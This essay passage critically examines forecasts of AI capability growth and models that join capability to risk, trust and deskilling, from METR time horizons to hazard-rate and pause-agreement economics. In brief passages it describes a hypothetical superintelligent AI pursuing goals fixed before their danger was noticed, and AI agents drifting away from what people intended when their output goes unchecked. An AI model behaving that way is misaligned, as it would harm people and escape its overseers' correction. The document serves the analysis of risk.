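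The change of tasks in January 2026 made the measured trend faster again. The new suite shortened METR's estimate of the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, even though the systems had not changed. Anyone who scores a 2025 forecast against the new estimates should allow for the change of tasks.

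Errors in the human task times are a less likely explanation for the faster trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertain human times and for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, whereas the gap between 212 and 131 days is nearly 40%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easier tasks, which could change the doubling time.

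### A forecast with stated odds

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a prediction on 14 January 2026 that included probabilities, which makes it easier to score. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best 50% horizon at the time was about five hours. Extrapolating the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth was real, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

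Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Growth from five hours in late November to 24 hours at the end of the following year implies a doubling time of a little under six months. At that pace, a 12-hour system would have arrived in early July, about five months after Opus 4.6 did. By March, Cotra considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

That is a judgement about the path, since her forecast was for the end of the year. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers the whole range between her 20th and 80th percentiles. Her median and 80th percentile both lie beyond the 16 hours that METR treated as the limit of reliable measurement. The task suite in use when she made the forecast could not have distinguished a 24-hour system from a 40-hour one.

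### The logistic ceiling

Ge and colleagues stress that they did not aim to produce a rigorous forecast, and they ask others to check which models predict better as new data arrive. Their single logistic curve is easy to check because it implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The measurements for o3 and Grok 4, which were released on either side of the curve's inflection point, narrow this to roughly 3.1 to 3.7 hours.

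Claude Opus 4.5's measured time horizon had already exceeded the ceiling when the paper appeared in February 2026. The model came out five days after the newest system in the paper's data, and METR measured it on the original tasks, so the results are comparable. Its time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes is between 30% and 60% above the ceiling, but the 95% interval starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this measurement alone can't rule the ceiling out.

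Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the logistic curve, but METR measured it on the new task suite. The second row of the table roughly corrects for this by raising the curve's ceiling by 55%, the amount by which the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon. The competing forecast is an exponential that starts from GPT-5 and doubles every seven months, with the same correction.

| System | Logistic ceiling | Seven-month exponential | Measured |
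|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 3.1–3.7 h | 3.3 h | 4.8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new tasks | 4.8–5.7 h | 6.4 h | 12.0 h |

The two forecasts were about equally wrong for the first system. For the second, the exponential missed by 0.9 doublings (5.6 hours) and the logistic by at least 1.1 doublings (6.3 hours). The correction favors the logistic, since the new tasks raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11%.

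A later measurement shows that this ceiling was too low. In METR's data at 80% success, which Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. Even with a slope of 1, which is steeper than the slope for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be 16 hours. The seven-month exponential that Ge and colleagues were arguing against was also wrong, because it was much too slow.

### The two-part model after July 2026

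Their two-part model, which treats reasoning as a separate source of growth, is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only after that. Until then, it shares the exponential's errors, including the forecast for Opus 4.6, which was too low. The plateau needs a separate test because a model can have the right shape and still start its plateau from the wrong level.

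Too little time has passed to check the forecast against later results. If growth had stopped on 3 July, an exponential with a seven-month doubling time would be only 65% above the actual level by early December, which is less than METR's factor-of-two measurement error. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential would be about 2.4 times the actual level, a gap just large enough to notice if the tests could measure such long horizons reliably.

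METR's November update does not provide that measurement. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure", and Newsroom America reports that the human times for the new, much longer tasks are estimates. A proper test would measure systems from before and after July on the same long tasks, then refit the two-part model to the older systems' new scores.

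Less direct evidence is mixed. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. That doesn't look like a plateau, but results from only two dates can't show whether progress slowed in between. Naam finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A bend in June would produce this pattern, but so could the difference between benchmarks and messy work, or OpenAI's changes to its method between reports.

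Anthropic's capability index gives the best reason so far to doubt the predicted plateau. METR found that the index's pace of increase had nearly doubled, and The Indian Express reports that this finding covers models that finished training between July and October 2026. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's similar index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If that still holds, horizons kept growing past the predicted bend. However, this inference relies on a company's internal index and a conversion that nobody has checked at this level.

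### AI 2027's superexponential path

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its timeline forecast weighted exponential and superexponential growth in time horizons about equally. The scenario followed a fast path, so results that don't match it would be evidence against the superexponential curve but not against the whole forecast.

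In the first checks, progress was behind the scenario's forecasts. In the thread started by tdo in August 2025, one commenter noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, about half the expected gain. Another commenter pointed out that the superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes, more than three doublings short. The commenter called this strong evidence against the model and did not expect a system with eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

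That prediction about 2025 was right, but Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the line was only a few months early. The measurement is near the top of METR's range, where a few tasks can change the result a lot. Even so, the August verdict would have seemed much too harsh by the following spring.

The path then steepened. According to Naam, it projected that by late 2026 systems would complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A working month is 167 hours, so even 40 hours is more than two doublings short of a month. Todd's estimate is also extrapolated from an index rather than a measured horizon.

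Naam's own comparison gives a much larger gap. He estimates the real task length at 80% success to be about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and concludes that the scenario overestimates it by a factor of more than 100. This is a useful warning to anyone planning around the scenario, but it does not meet the requirement to keep the measuring method unchanged. Naam acknowledges that the forecasters used METR's definition of task length and expected a large gap between benchmarks and daily work.

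The scenario's forecast of research speed, however, may have been too slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s timeline. That depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Benchmark scores and task length have thus lagged the scenario, while research speed, the variable its authors cared about most, may be ahead of it. They have since revised their forecasts.

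### A backtest on benchmark scores

Researchers can sometimes use a backtest instead of waiting for new results. They fit a curve to only the earlier part of an existing dataset and check how well it predicts the later part. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

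They compared six methods. Two use a logistic curve to predict a benchmark score directly from either release date or training compute. The other four use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then a logistic curve to convert that measure into a score. One ability measure is the Elo rating, based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of their time.

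| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods assume that ability rises in a straight line over time and that test scores follow a logistic curve. The ranking is uncertain because the Elo method came second when it used release dates but last when it used compute, and because only a few models in each group counted as the best of their time. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

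Pimpale and colleagues then made such forecasts for January 2026. They used release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for almost all leading models. They assumed a simple set-up with little tuning for the lower figures and the best set-ups on public leaderboards for the higher ones.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Date for the target level (95% interval) |
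|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench, on cybersecurity | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench, on AI research | 0.73 | – | 1, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The SWE-bench figures in tdo's thread can be used to check the forecast before its January 2026 target date. The best public set-up using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62% around the start of 2025. A logistic curve from there to the forecast 87% a year later passes through 70% in early April and 79% in early August. The actual scores were about 64% and 75%, so the forecast was six points too high in April and four in August. Both errors were within the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points, and the forecast was closer than *AI 2027*'s 85% for the end of August. Pimpale and colleagues had worried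 that their forecast would be too low, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models that predated reasoning models.

Performance on RE-Bench jumped around the forecast date. On four of its five problems, METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 passed between none and half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, passed between 86% and 100%. METR's passes and failures can't be converted into the forecast's average score, so they can't confirm the 0.73. But they show how much the accuracy of a forecast for a given month can depend on whether one model is released just before or just after it. The interval for reaching expert level spans nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would fall inside it.

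### Solar power, births and world population

Forecasters in other fields have longer records. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, collects cases in which experts predicted a levelling-off too early. One case is solar power, for which he uses A.E. Hoekstra's comparison of successive projections from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Each edition projected that the amount of new solar capacity would level off or even fall slightly, but it kept growing at about the same rate.

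Annual additions are the slope of total capacity, so predicting that they will stop growing now places the inflection point in the present. Repeating the prediction each year moves the inflection point forward by a year. The error also compounds. If annual additions grow by 25% a year and a forecaster expects them to stay flat, the forecast is 20% too low after one year and 67% too low after five.

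Alexander's other example is the United Nations' birth-rate projections for countries where births are falling. The projections kept showing the fall slowing soon, but the actual rates kept falling steadily. He accepts that the fall must end eventually and may have ended last year in South Korea.

These cases show that experts can make the same mistake for years. They don't show how often predicted plateaus fail to arrive, because Alexander chose them as famous failures, and a fair count would also include the plateaus that came on time. They are still useful for checking forecasters who publish regularly. If a forecaster's errors are consistently in the same direction, the next forecast needs a correction, even if nobody yet understands the cause.

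World population is a failure in the other direction. Von Foerster's 1960 formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. Its growth rate in 1960 was about 1.5% a year, so the natural rival is an exponential that starts at the same level and keeps that rate. All figures in the table are in billions of people.

| Year | Von Foerster's hyperbola | Exponential | Actual population |
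|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

The hyperbola's forecast for 1990, 30 years ahead, missed the world's population by 4%, compared with 17% for the exponential. Anyone comparing the two curves in 1990 would have had good grounds for preferring the hyperbola, even though it reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. By 2020 the hyperbola was too high by a factor of 3.6, while the exponential was only 13% too low.

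A hyperbola can pass an out-of-sample test for decades and still be useless for its most dramatic prediction. The 1990 result was good evidence about the years just after 1990 but little evidence about 2026, because birth rates were already falling.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

In May 2026, Alexander proposed Lindy's Law, which uses only a trend's age, as the default when nobody understands the process behind the trend. He gives the example of a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees a sign saying that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a long cycle. If the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

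The rule's formula follows from one assumption, that the visitor arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Let T be the trend's age and R the time it has left. The fraction of its life already over, T/(T + R), is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within y years if that fraction is greater than T/(T + y), which has probability

1 − T/(T + y) = y/(T + y).

Alexander states the rule both as an average and as a median, and the two versions give different probabilities. His 22% chance of a change within two years, which counts the trend's age from 2019, assumes a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Under a Pareto distribution, a trend of age T has a (T/(T + y))^α chance of surviving another y years. With α = 1, the median time left is seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. For the average to be seven years, α has to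 be 2, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%. Alexander says he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI.

The start date matters even more. He mentions 2017, the year he gives for OpenAI's first GPT model, as an alternative to 2019. METR's horizons seem to have started growing faster in 2024, and Anthropic's index in October 2025.

| Trend counted from | Age | Chance of a change within two years, α = 1 | α = 2 |
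|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |
| October 2025 | about 1 year | 67% | 89% |

The same rule gives anything from 18% to 89%, depending on these two choices. The start date is hard to choose because people often recognise a trend's most recent change only afterwards. In March 2025, METR's trend looked six years old, but later data showed a speed-up that had probably begun in 2024.

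The assumption that observers arrive at a random time is also doubtful. A tourist may pass a geyser at any point in its cycle, but people start forecasting a technology when its progress becomes striking. The trend has less time left than the rule implies if interest peaks late in a boom, and more if interest peaks early, as word of a new technology spreads.

Alexander uses Lindy's Law to argue that anyone who says AI will never reach a frightening level should either model the process or explain why the law isn't their default. This is a reasonable reply to people who expect an immediate plateau, but the law also limits long extrapolations. At four months per doubling, going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to the AI Futures Project's 125-year horizon takes about 4.8 years. Even with the start date and distribution that Alexander chose, there is a 41% chance that the trend changes before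 then.

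## Models that join capability to risk and trust

A capability curve can estimate when the first AI system with a 125-year time horizon will arrive, but not how dangerous that system would be or whether people would trust it. Modellers who want dates for those outcomes add a curve for risk or trust and a rule that joins it to the capability curve. In the simplest of these convergence models, every curve depends only on time. In more elaborate ones, risk or trust depends on capability, so faster progress changes that curve too.

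*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws a typical crossing of two curves, with capability instead of time on the horizontal axis. As AI becomes more capable, the error rate that society would tolerate falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying a system's safety grows exponentially. Yao shades the region where the required safety costs too much to verify. However, the theorem behind the first curve proves only that the tolerated error rate approaches zero as capability grows without limit. A rate that fell much more slowly, as 1/C or 1/log C, where C is capability, would also satisfy it. The crossing point also depends on how Yao scaled the two vertical axes.

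### An invented example

Here is an invented convergence model, whose numbers describe no real system. Capability follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,

c(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8(t − 2028))),

where t is the calendar year, and the critical threshold is 0.9. Trust starts at 1 at the beginning of 2025 and decays at a continuous rate of 15% a year:

T(t) = exp(−0.15(t − 2025)).

Capability reaches 0.9 when exp(−0.8(t − 2028)) equals 1/9, which gives t = 2028 + ln 9 / 0.8, or late 2030. Trust halves after ln 2 / 0.15, or about 4.6 years. The table shows how the dates change when the modeller changes one number.

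| Change | Capability reaches 0.9 | Trust has halved | The curves meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 | August 2029 | June 2028 |
| Ceiling of 1.2 | Mid-2029 | August 2029 | February 2028 |
| Ceiling of 0.85 | Never | August 2029 | November 2028 |
| Trust starts at 0.7 | Late 2030 | August 2029 | October 2027 |

Raising the ceiling to 1.2 makes the curve reach the threshold about 16 months earlier. It also raises the curve by 20% at every date, including past dates, where the curve may no longer match the data. Moving the inflection point less than three months later makes the early levels almost identical to those of the old curve, and the new curve still reaches the threshold in August 2029.

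The last row changes only the scale of trust, as a differently worded survey question might, and this moves the crossing by eight months. In every row, trust halves in August 2029 however many accidents happen in the four years before, because its equation has no term for events. All these dates follow from the chosen forms and numbers, so the calculation adds no evidence that the forms are right.

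### The unstated assumptions

Whoever writes down these equations also accepts several claims about the world, usually without stating them:

- A single number describes capability. A system that writes excellent software and has poor judgement gets one score, although the danger may come from one particular skill.
- Time drives the curves. A year in which governments spend heavily on safety moves risk and trust exactly as far as a year in which they spend nothing.
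- The rates stay constant. The 0.8 and the 15% hold for as long as the forecast runs, whereas growth in METR's time horizons appears to have sped up in 2024.
- The modeller knows the ceiling, which early data can't supply.
- Risk and trust have no effect on capability. In practice customers can stop buying a product they distrust, and governments can halt its development.
- Trust never recovers, and a threshold stays crossed.

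The last of these is easy to relax. Suppose that trust decays at 15% a year as before, but people also regain a share r of the missing trust each year:

T′ = −0.15T + r(1 − T).

If trust recovers at rate r, it settles at r/(0.15 + r) instead of zero. With r at 10% a year, trust halves in early 2032. With r at 15%, it approaches one half without reaching it. A modeller who leaves out recovery therefore assumes that trust will eventually halve.

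### From a hazard rate to a total risk

Risk needs more care than trust, because a yearly risk accumulates. Write λ for the hazard rate of an event that hasn't happened yet. The chance of getting through a very short time dt without the event is 1 − λdt. Multiplying those chances over a longer period gives the chance of no event at all,

exp(−Λ), where Λ = ∫λ dt.

Λ is the cumulative hazard. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives Λ = 0.12, so the probability of the event is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

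If the hazard starts at 2% a year and decays at 5% a year, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The chance that the event never happens is exp(−0.4), or 67%. This chance is sensitive to the decay rate, falling to 45% if the hazard decays at 2.5% a year and rising to 82% if it decays at 10%.

| Hazard, starting at 2% a year | No event in 100 years | No event in 1,000 years | No event ever |
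|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 14% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Decays at 5% a year | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Decays at 5% a year to a floor of 0.1% | 62% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.02/(1 + 0.05t), with t in years | 49% | 21% | 0 |

The event is certain in the long run if the hazard is constant or has a floor above zero, however low. It is also certain in the last row, where the hazard falls toward zero, at first by the same 5% a year. The decline then slows so much that the hazard's sum over time grows without limit, as the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does in Ord's argument about research cycles.

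### Where the falling hazard comes from

Modellers borrowed the idea that the danger is temporary from writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) supplies some widely used estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports Ord's figures for this century as about 10% from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from all natural causes together. On these figures, a civilisation that had eliminated the risks from its own technology would face a risk more than a thousand times lower. Natural risk would remain, but at one in 10,000 a century, the chance of survival would take almost 700,000 years to fall by half.

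Much moral argument depends on whether the hazard falls over time. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. A simple calculation shows why the hazard's path matters here. With a constant hazard of 2% a year, humanity can expect another 50 years, and removing all danger for one year raises that to 51. If the hazard starts at 2% and decays at 5% a year, removing the first year's danger raises the chance of surviving indefinitely from 67.0% to 68.4%.

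Economists have given a reason to expect the fall. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, restate, the hazard is

λ = a · C^ε · G^(−β),

where C is consumption, G is the stock of safety goods and a is a constant. If consumption grows at rate g and safety goods at rate s, the hazard changes at rate εg − βs. It decays exponentially whenever βs is larger than εg. With ε and β both equal to 1 and consumption growing at 2% a year, safety goods would have to grow at 7% a year to produce the 5% decay in the example above.

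*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains why a society might shift its inventors from consumer goods to safety once it is rich enough. As people get richer, an additional purchase adds less to their lives, while an additional chance of staying alive is worth as much as ever. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous period before that shift a "time of perils" and argues that faster growth raises risk at first but improves the odds of surviving it.

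In a later paper also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) add that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology. In the abstract of a further version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. They assume that some risky technology already exists, so stagnation isn't safe.

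Aschenbrenner concedes that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the hazard grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly. A second objection is that the required sacrifice may be implausible. In the version with Trammell, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, humanity survives only if the share of output it consumes falls towards zero fast enough, so nearly all output eventually goes to safety.

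Growiec and Prettner examine what happens if nobody makes the shift. They imagine a superintelligent AI that runs the economy with goals fixed before anyone noticed that consumption was raising the hazard. Even if the hazard grows only with the logarithm of consumption, or levels off at an upper bound, it never falls in a growing economy, so extinction becomes certain in the long run.

Readers raised a different problem in an online discussion of the model in Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. One imagined growth stopping for 1,000 years. In the model, the hazard rate would stay constant and the total risk would keep accumulating, but the reader expected the hazard rate to drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technology.

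The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk, which McAleese uses, makes this objection precise. State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition and builds up with time. Step risk comes from making a dangerous transition. If C now stands for the level of technology, a hazard with both parts is

λ = h(C) + k(C) · C′.

The total step risk is ∫k(C)C′dt = ∫k(C)dC, which does not depend on time. Doubling the speed of progress halves the total state risk but leaves the total step risk unchanged. The argument that acceleration saves lives by shortening each stage therefore applies only to state risk. If faster progress also leaves less time for safety research, acceleration can increase step risk.

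Another commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubted that wealth was the important variable. Fear of conquest can make a country build dangerous weapons no matter how rich it is. The economic case for a falling hazard is strongest where one decision-maker chooses for everyone, but several rival companies and governments are developing AI.

### McAleese's straight line

McAleese asks whether delaying superintelligent AI would reduce existential risk. He represents capability only by the date a superintelligent AI is created. His risk curve gives the chance, for each possible date, that an AI created then would cause an existential catastrophe. He assumes this chance is 50% in 2022 and falls by about one percentage point for each year of research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

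Both numbers are McAleese's own guesses. He thinks the risk might be 90% or more without any alignment research. Ord's 10% already allows for serious effort during the century, so McAleese places the risk in 2022 between the two. He draws a straight line because he expects opposing effects to roughly cancel out. The easy problems run out, but more researchers join the field, and their experiments become more relevant as superintelligence approaches. He adds that the average rate of progress will be linear even if progress isn't, but every curve has an average rate, so this gives no reason to prefer a line.

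McAleese suggests treating the problem as solved when the risk falls to about one in 1,000, which takes 50 years if it declines linearly, as he assumes. If each year of research instead removed 2% of the remaining risk, the first year would still lower it by one percentage point, but after 50 years the risk would still be 18%. Reaching one in 1,000 would take about 310 years.

McAleese's conclusion about delay partly withstands such errors. He estimates that a year's delay adds only 0.003 percentage points of risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar dangers, about 300 times less than the one point of AI risk it removes. Even if alignment research worked ten times more slowly than he guessed, delay would still remove far more risk than it adds from these dangers. The result is less certain for engineered pandemics and other new technologies. Using Ord's figures,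 McAleese puts their combined risk at about 8% this century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. With the same tenfold error, a year's delay would remove about 0.1 points of AI risk, almost equal to the risk it adds, so the claim that an order-of-magnitude estimate is good enough holds only for the first comparison.

### Trust that erodes

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), ties trust to how fast the cost of automating tasks falls relative to the cost of checking the results. Automation keeps getting cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow. Checking depends on experienced people, whose time is scarce, and on how long mistakes take to show, which can range from milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler to years for a bad venture capital investment.

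A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to have a person check the result when the cost of checking is below its verification budget. Let m_A be the share of tasks that pass the automation test and m_H the share that pass the checking test. The measurability gap is m_A − m_H, and trust changes according to

τ′ = B − η(m_A − m_H).

Here τ, from 0 to 1, is how closely AI agents keep to what people intended. B combines deliberate safety work with the good behaviour that AI picks up from human data, and η is how strongly the gap pulls the agents away from those intentions. Catalini and colleagues describe a fall in τ as the erosion of trust, but τ is a property of the agents and could fall while public confidence rises.

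Unlike trust in the invented example, τ can recover, because it falls only while the gap exceeds B/η. If B is 0.05 a year and η is 0.2, for example, the break-even gap is 0.25. With a gap of 0.5, τ loses 0.05 a year and takes ten years to fall from 1 to 0.5. If better tools for checking narrow the gap to 0.2, τ rises again. The decline is linear when the gap is constant and steepens when the gap widens, so τ has no fixed half-life.

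The model also lets low trust hold back capability. The volume of harmful, unchecked output is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of work done by AI agents and s is the share of tasks that firms can both automate and afford to check. This output uses up capital, and because computing power is a fixed share of capital, less remains to drive automation. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen in the meantime. Automating junior work removes the training from which experienced checkers come, and the checkers' own corrections become training data for AI. Having AI check AI is cheaper, but systems with the same blind spots may miss the same errors.

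These mechanisms are plausible, and some could be measured. In the core model, however, the economists assume only that the parameters are positive, without giving them numerical values. The equations can therefore show which changes would help or hurt, but they can't be used to predict a date.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, propose that trust decays exponentially with the number of places where a system is in use, rather than with time. They set trust equal to the product of all the terms (1 − e_k), which is approximately exp(−Σe_k), where e_k is the chance of a trust-damaging incident in place k. The formula has no term for recovery, and they leave its full calibration to future work.

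If incidents are independent, the product is the probability that none has happened anywhere. It measures trust only if a single incident destroys all trust. Baciak and colleagues cite 700 million weekly interactions with ChatGPT by July 2025 to illustrate wide exposure. If each interaction had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an incident, trust under this formula would halve in the first week and fall below 0.1% by the tenth. A usable version would need to specify how much trust one incident destroys and how quickly people regain it.

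### A tipping point near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model people who lose their skills by handing work to AI. Human capability H, AI capability K and the delegated share of work D all run from 0 to 1:

H′ = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

D′ = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

In the equation for H, people learn at rate α on the work they still do themselves and forget at rate β as they delegate. The small number ε lets them relearn a skill they have almost lost. In the equation for D, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and social pressure of strength δ adds to this.

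When K is below 1, a population can settle at either of two extremes, fully skilled with no delegation or almost unskilled with complete delegation, depending on where it starts. The skilled state stops being stable when K reaches 1, because a small amount of delegation, D, among fully skilled people grows at a proportional rate of about γ(K − 1), which is negative only while K is below 1.

The threshold of 0.85 comes from simulations, while the equations have a tipping point at K = 1. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, repeating the run 50 times for each value of K.

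| AI capability, K | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues put the threshold where this decline is steepest. It comes before K = 1 because random variation pushes some people into the dependent state early, so a different amount of randomness could move it. They assumed that AI can do 70% of tasks and that social pressure has a strength of 0.5. Varying these and other parameters gave thresholds from 0.82 to 0.92.

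Each forgetting rate is calculated from a single measured decline, using the formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/time. Students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower without it, which gives 0.047 per session. Doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks detected 21% fewer growths without it, which gives 0.02 per week. The rates are 0.002 per month for airline pilots and 0.01 per month for users of satellite navigation. A single decline determines the rate exactly, whatever the true shape of the curve, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have no degrees of freedom.

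The reported factor of about 25 between the highest and lowest rates compares a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are expressed per month, the doctors' rate alone is more than 40 times the pilots'.

A larger test uses 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model has three parameters and reaches an R² of 0.946. It scores better than rivals with 16 and 30 parameters on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. This is an in-sample fit to a gradual decline that other changes in schools could have caused, and it provides no evidence of a tipping point. The fitted forgetting rate, 0.004, is below the range of 0.01 to 0.10 that Park and colleagues used to check the threshold. They note that slower forgetting raises the threshold.

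A real system's position on the scale, K, is the average of its scores on four tests, each divided by the score of human experts. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86 and later models get 0.94 to 0.96. By this measure, AI crossed the threshold in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. A lower estimate of GPT-4's result on the bar exam reduces its average to 0.83, back below the threshold. The choice of tests matters even more, because newer systems score close to the maximum on all four, and harder tests would lower their K without any change in what they can do.

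Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. They also hold K fixed throughout each simulation. If AI improved faster than people could forget or adjust, the outcome would depend on how fast K rose as well as on its level, which the table of final states can't show. The practical advice to do some work without AI depends less on the 0.85 threshold, because practice would preserve skills in any model where disuse erodes them. In the simulations at K = 0.9, making people do a fifth of their work without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31.

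### An exponential risk function

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in AI development by the United States and China. His capability index F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and more capable AI speeds up research. The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · F′] · exp(−S),

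where S is accumulated safety knowledge. The bracket contains a state risk and a step risk, and Gan assumes that they contribute equally at full speed. S grows by about 0.086 a month at the ordinary level of safety research. If capability stood still, the hazard would therefore halve every eight months, and after a year it would be 36% of its starting value.

Gan didn't measure the 0.086 but chose it to reproduce a worked example from the AI Futures Project. In that example, the full-speed transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a strict safety regime lowers the chance to about 40%. Gan represented that regime as a 12-month pause. A 75% chance is a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and the pause multiplies it by 0.36, which gives about 0.49, or a 39% chance. This match isn't a successful prediction, because Gan used the 40% to set the parameter.

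These inputs, which Gan labels as illustrative, lead to large benefits from a joint pause. With both countries racing, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, and a 12-month pause lowers it to 27%. With a 24-month pause, the chance is 7% if the first country to finish the transition ends the danger from both, or 79% if the other country's programme keeps running and adding risk until it finishes too.

His central date, month 18.9 of the pause, is also the point where a curve crosses a threshold. Each country could secretly resume research, and the other must find out in time to respond. If inspectors uncover a breach at a rate of m per month and the other country has w months to react, the chance of detecting the breach in time is 1 − exp(−mw), the same formula as for cumulative risk.

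In Gan's example, honouring the agreement is worth 2.5 units to each country, cheating without being caught 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating offers no advantage when mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The agreement gives a country 1.5 units more than an open race, but inspections reduce that gain by 27m units, so the country accepts only if m is at most 1.5/27. Together these conditions require w to be at least 6.9 months.

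The time the trailing country would need to catch up determines w. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, this time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The agreement fails at month 18.9, when the time drops below the required 6.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If they cost twice as much, it fails on the first day, because w would have to be 13.8 months. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" the values he gives to survival and control, so the estimate of 18.9 months is less accurate than its decimal place suggests.

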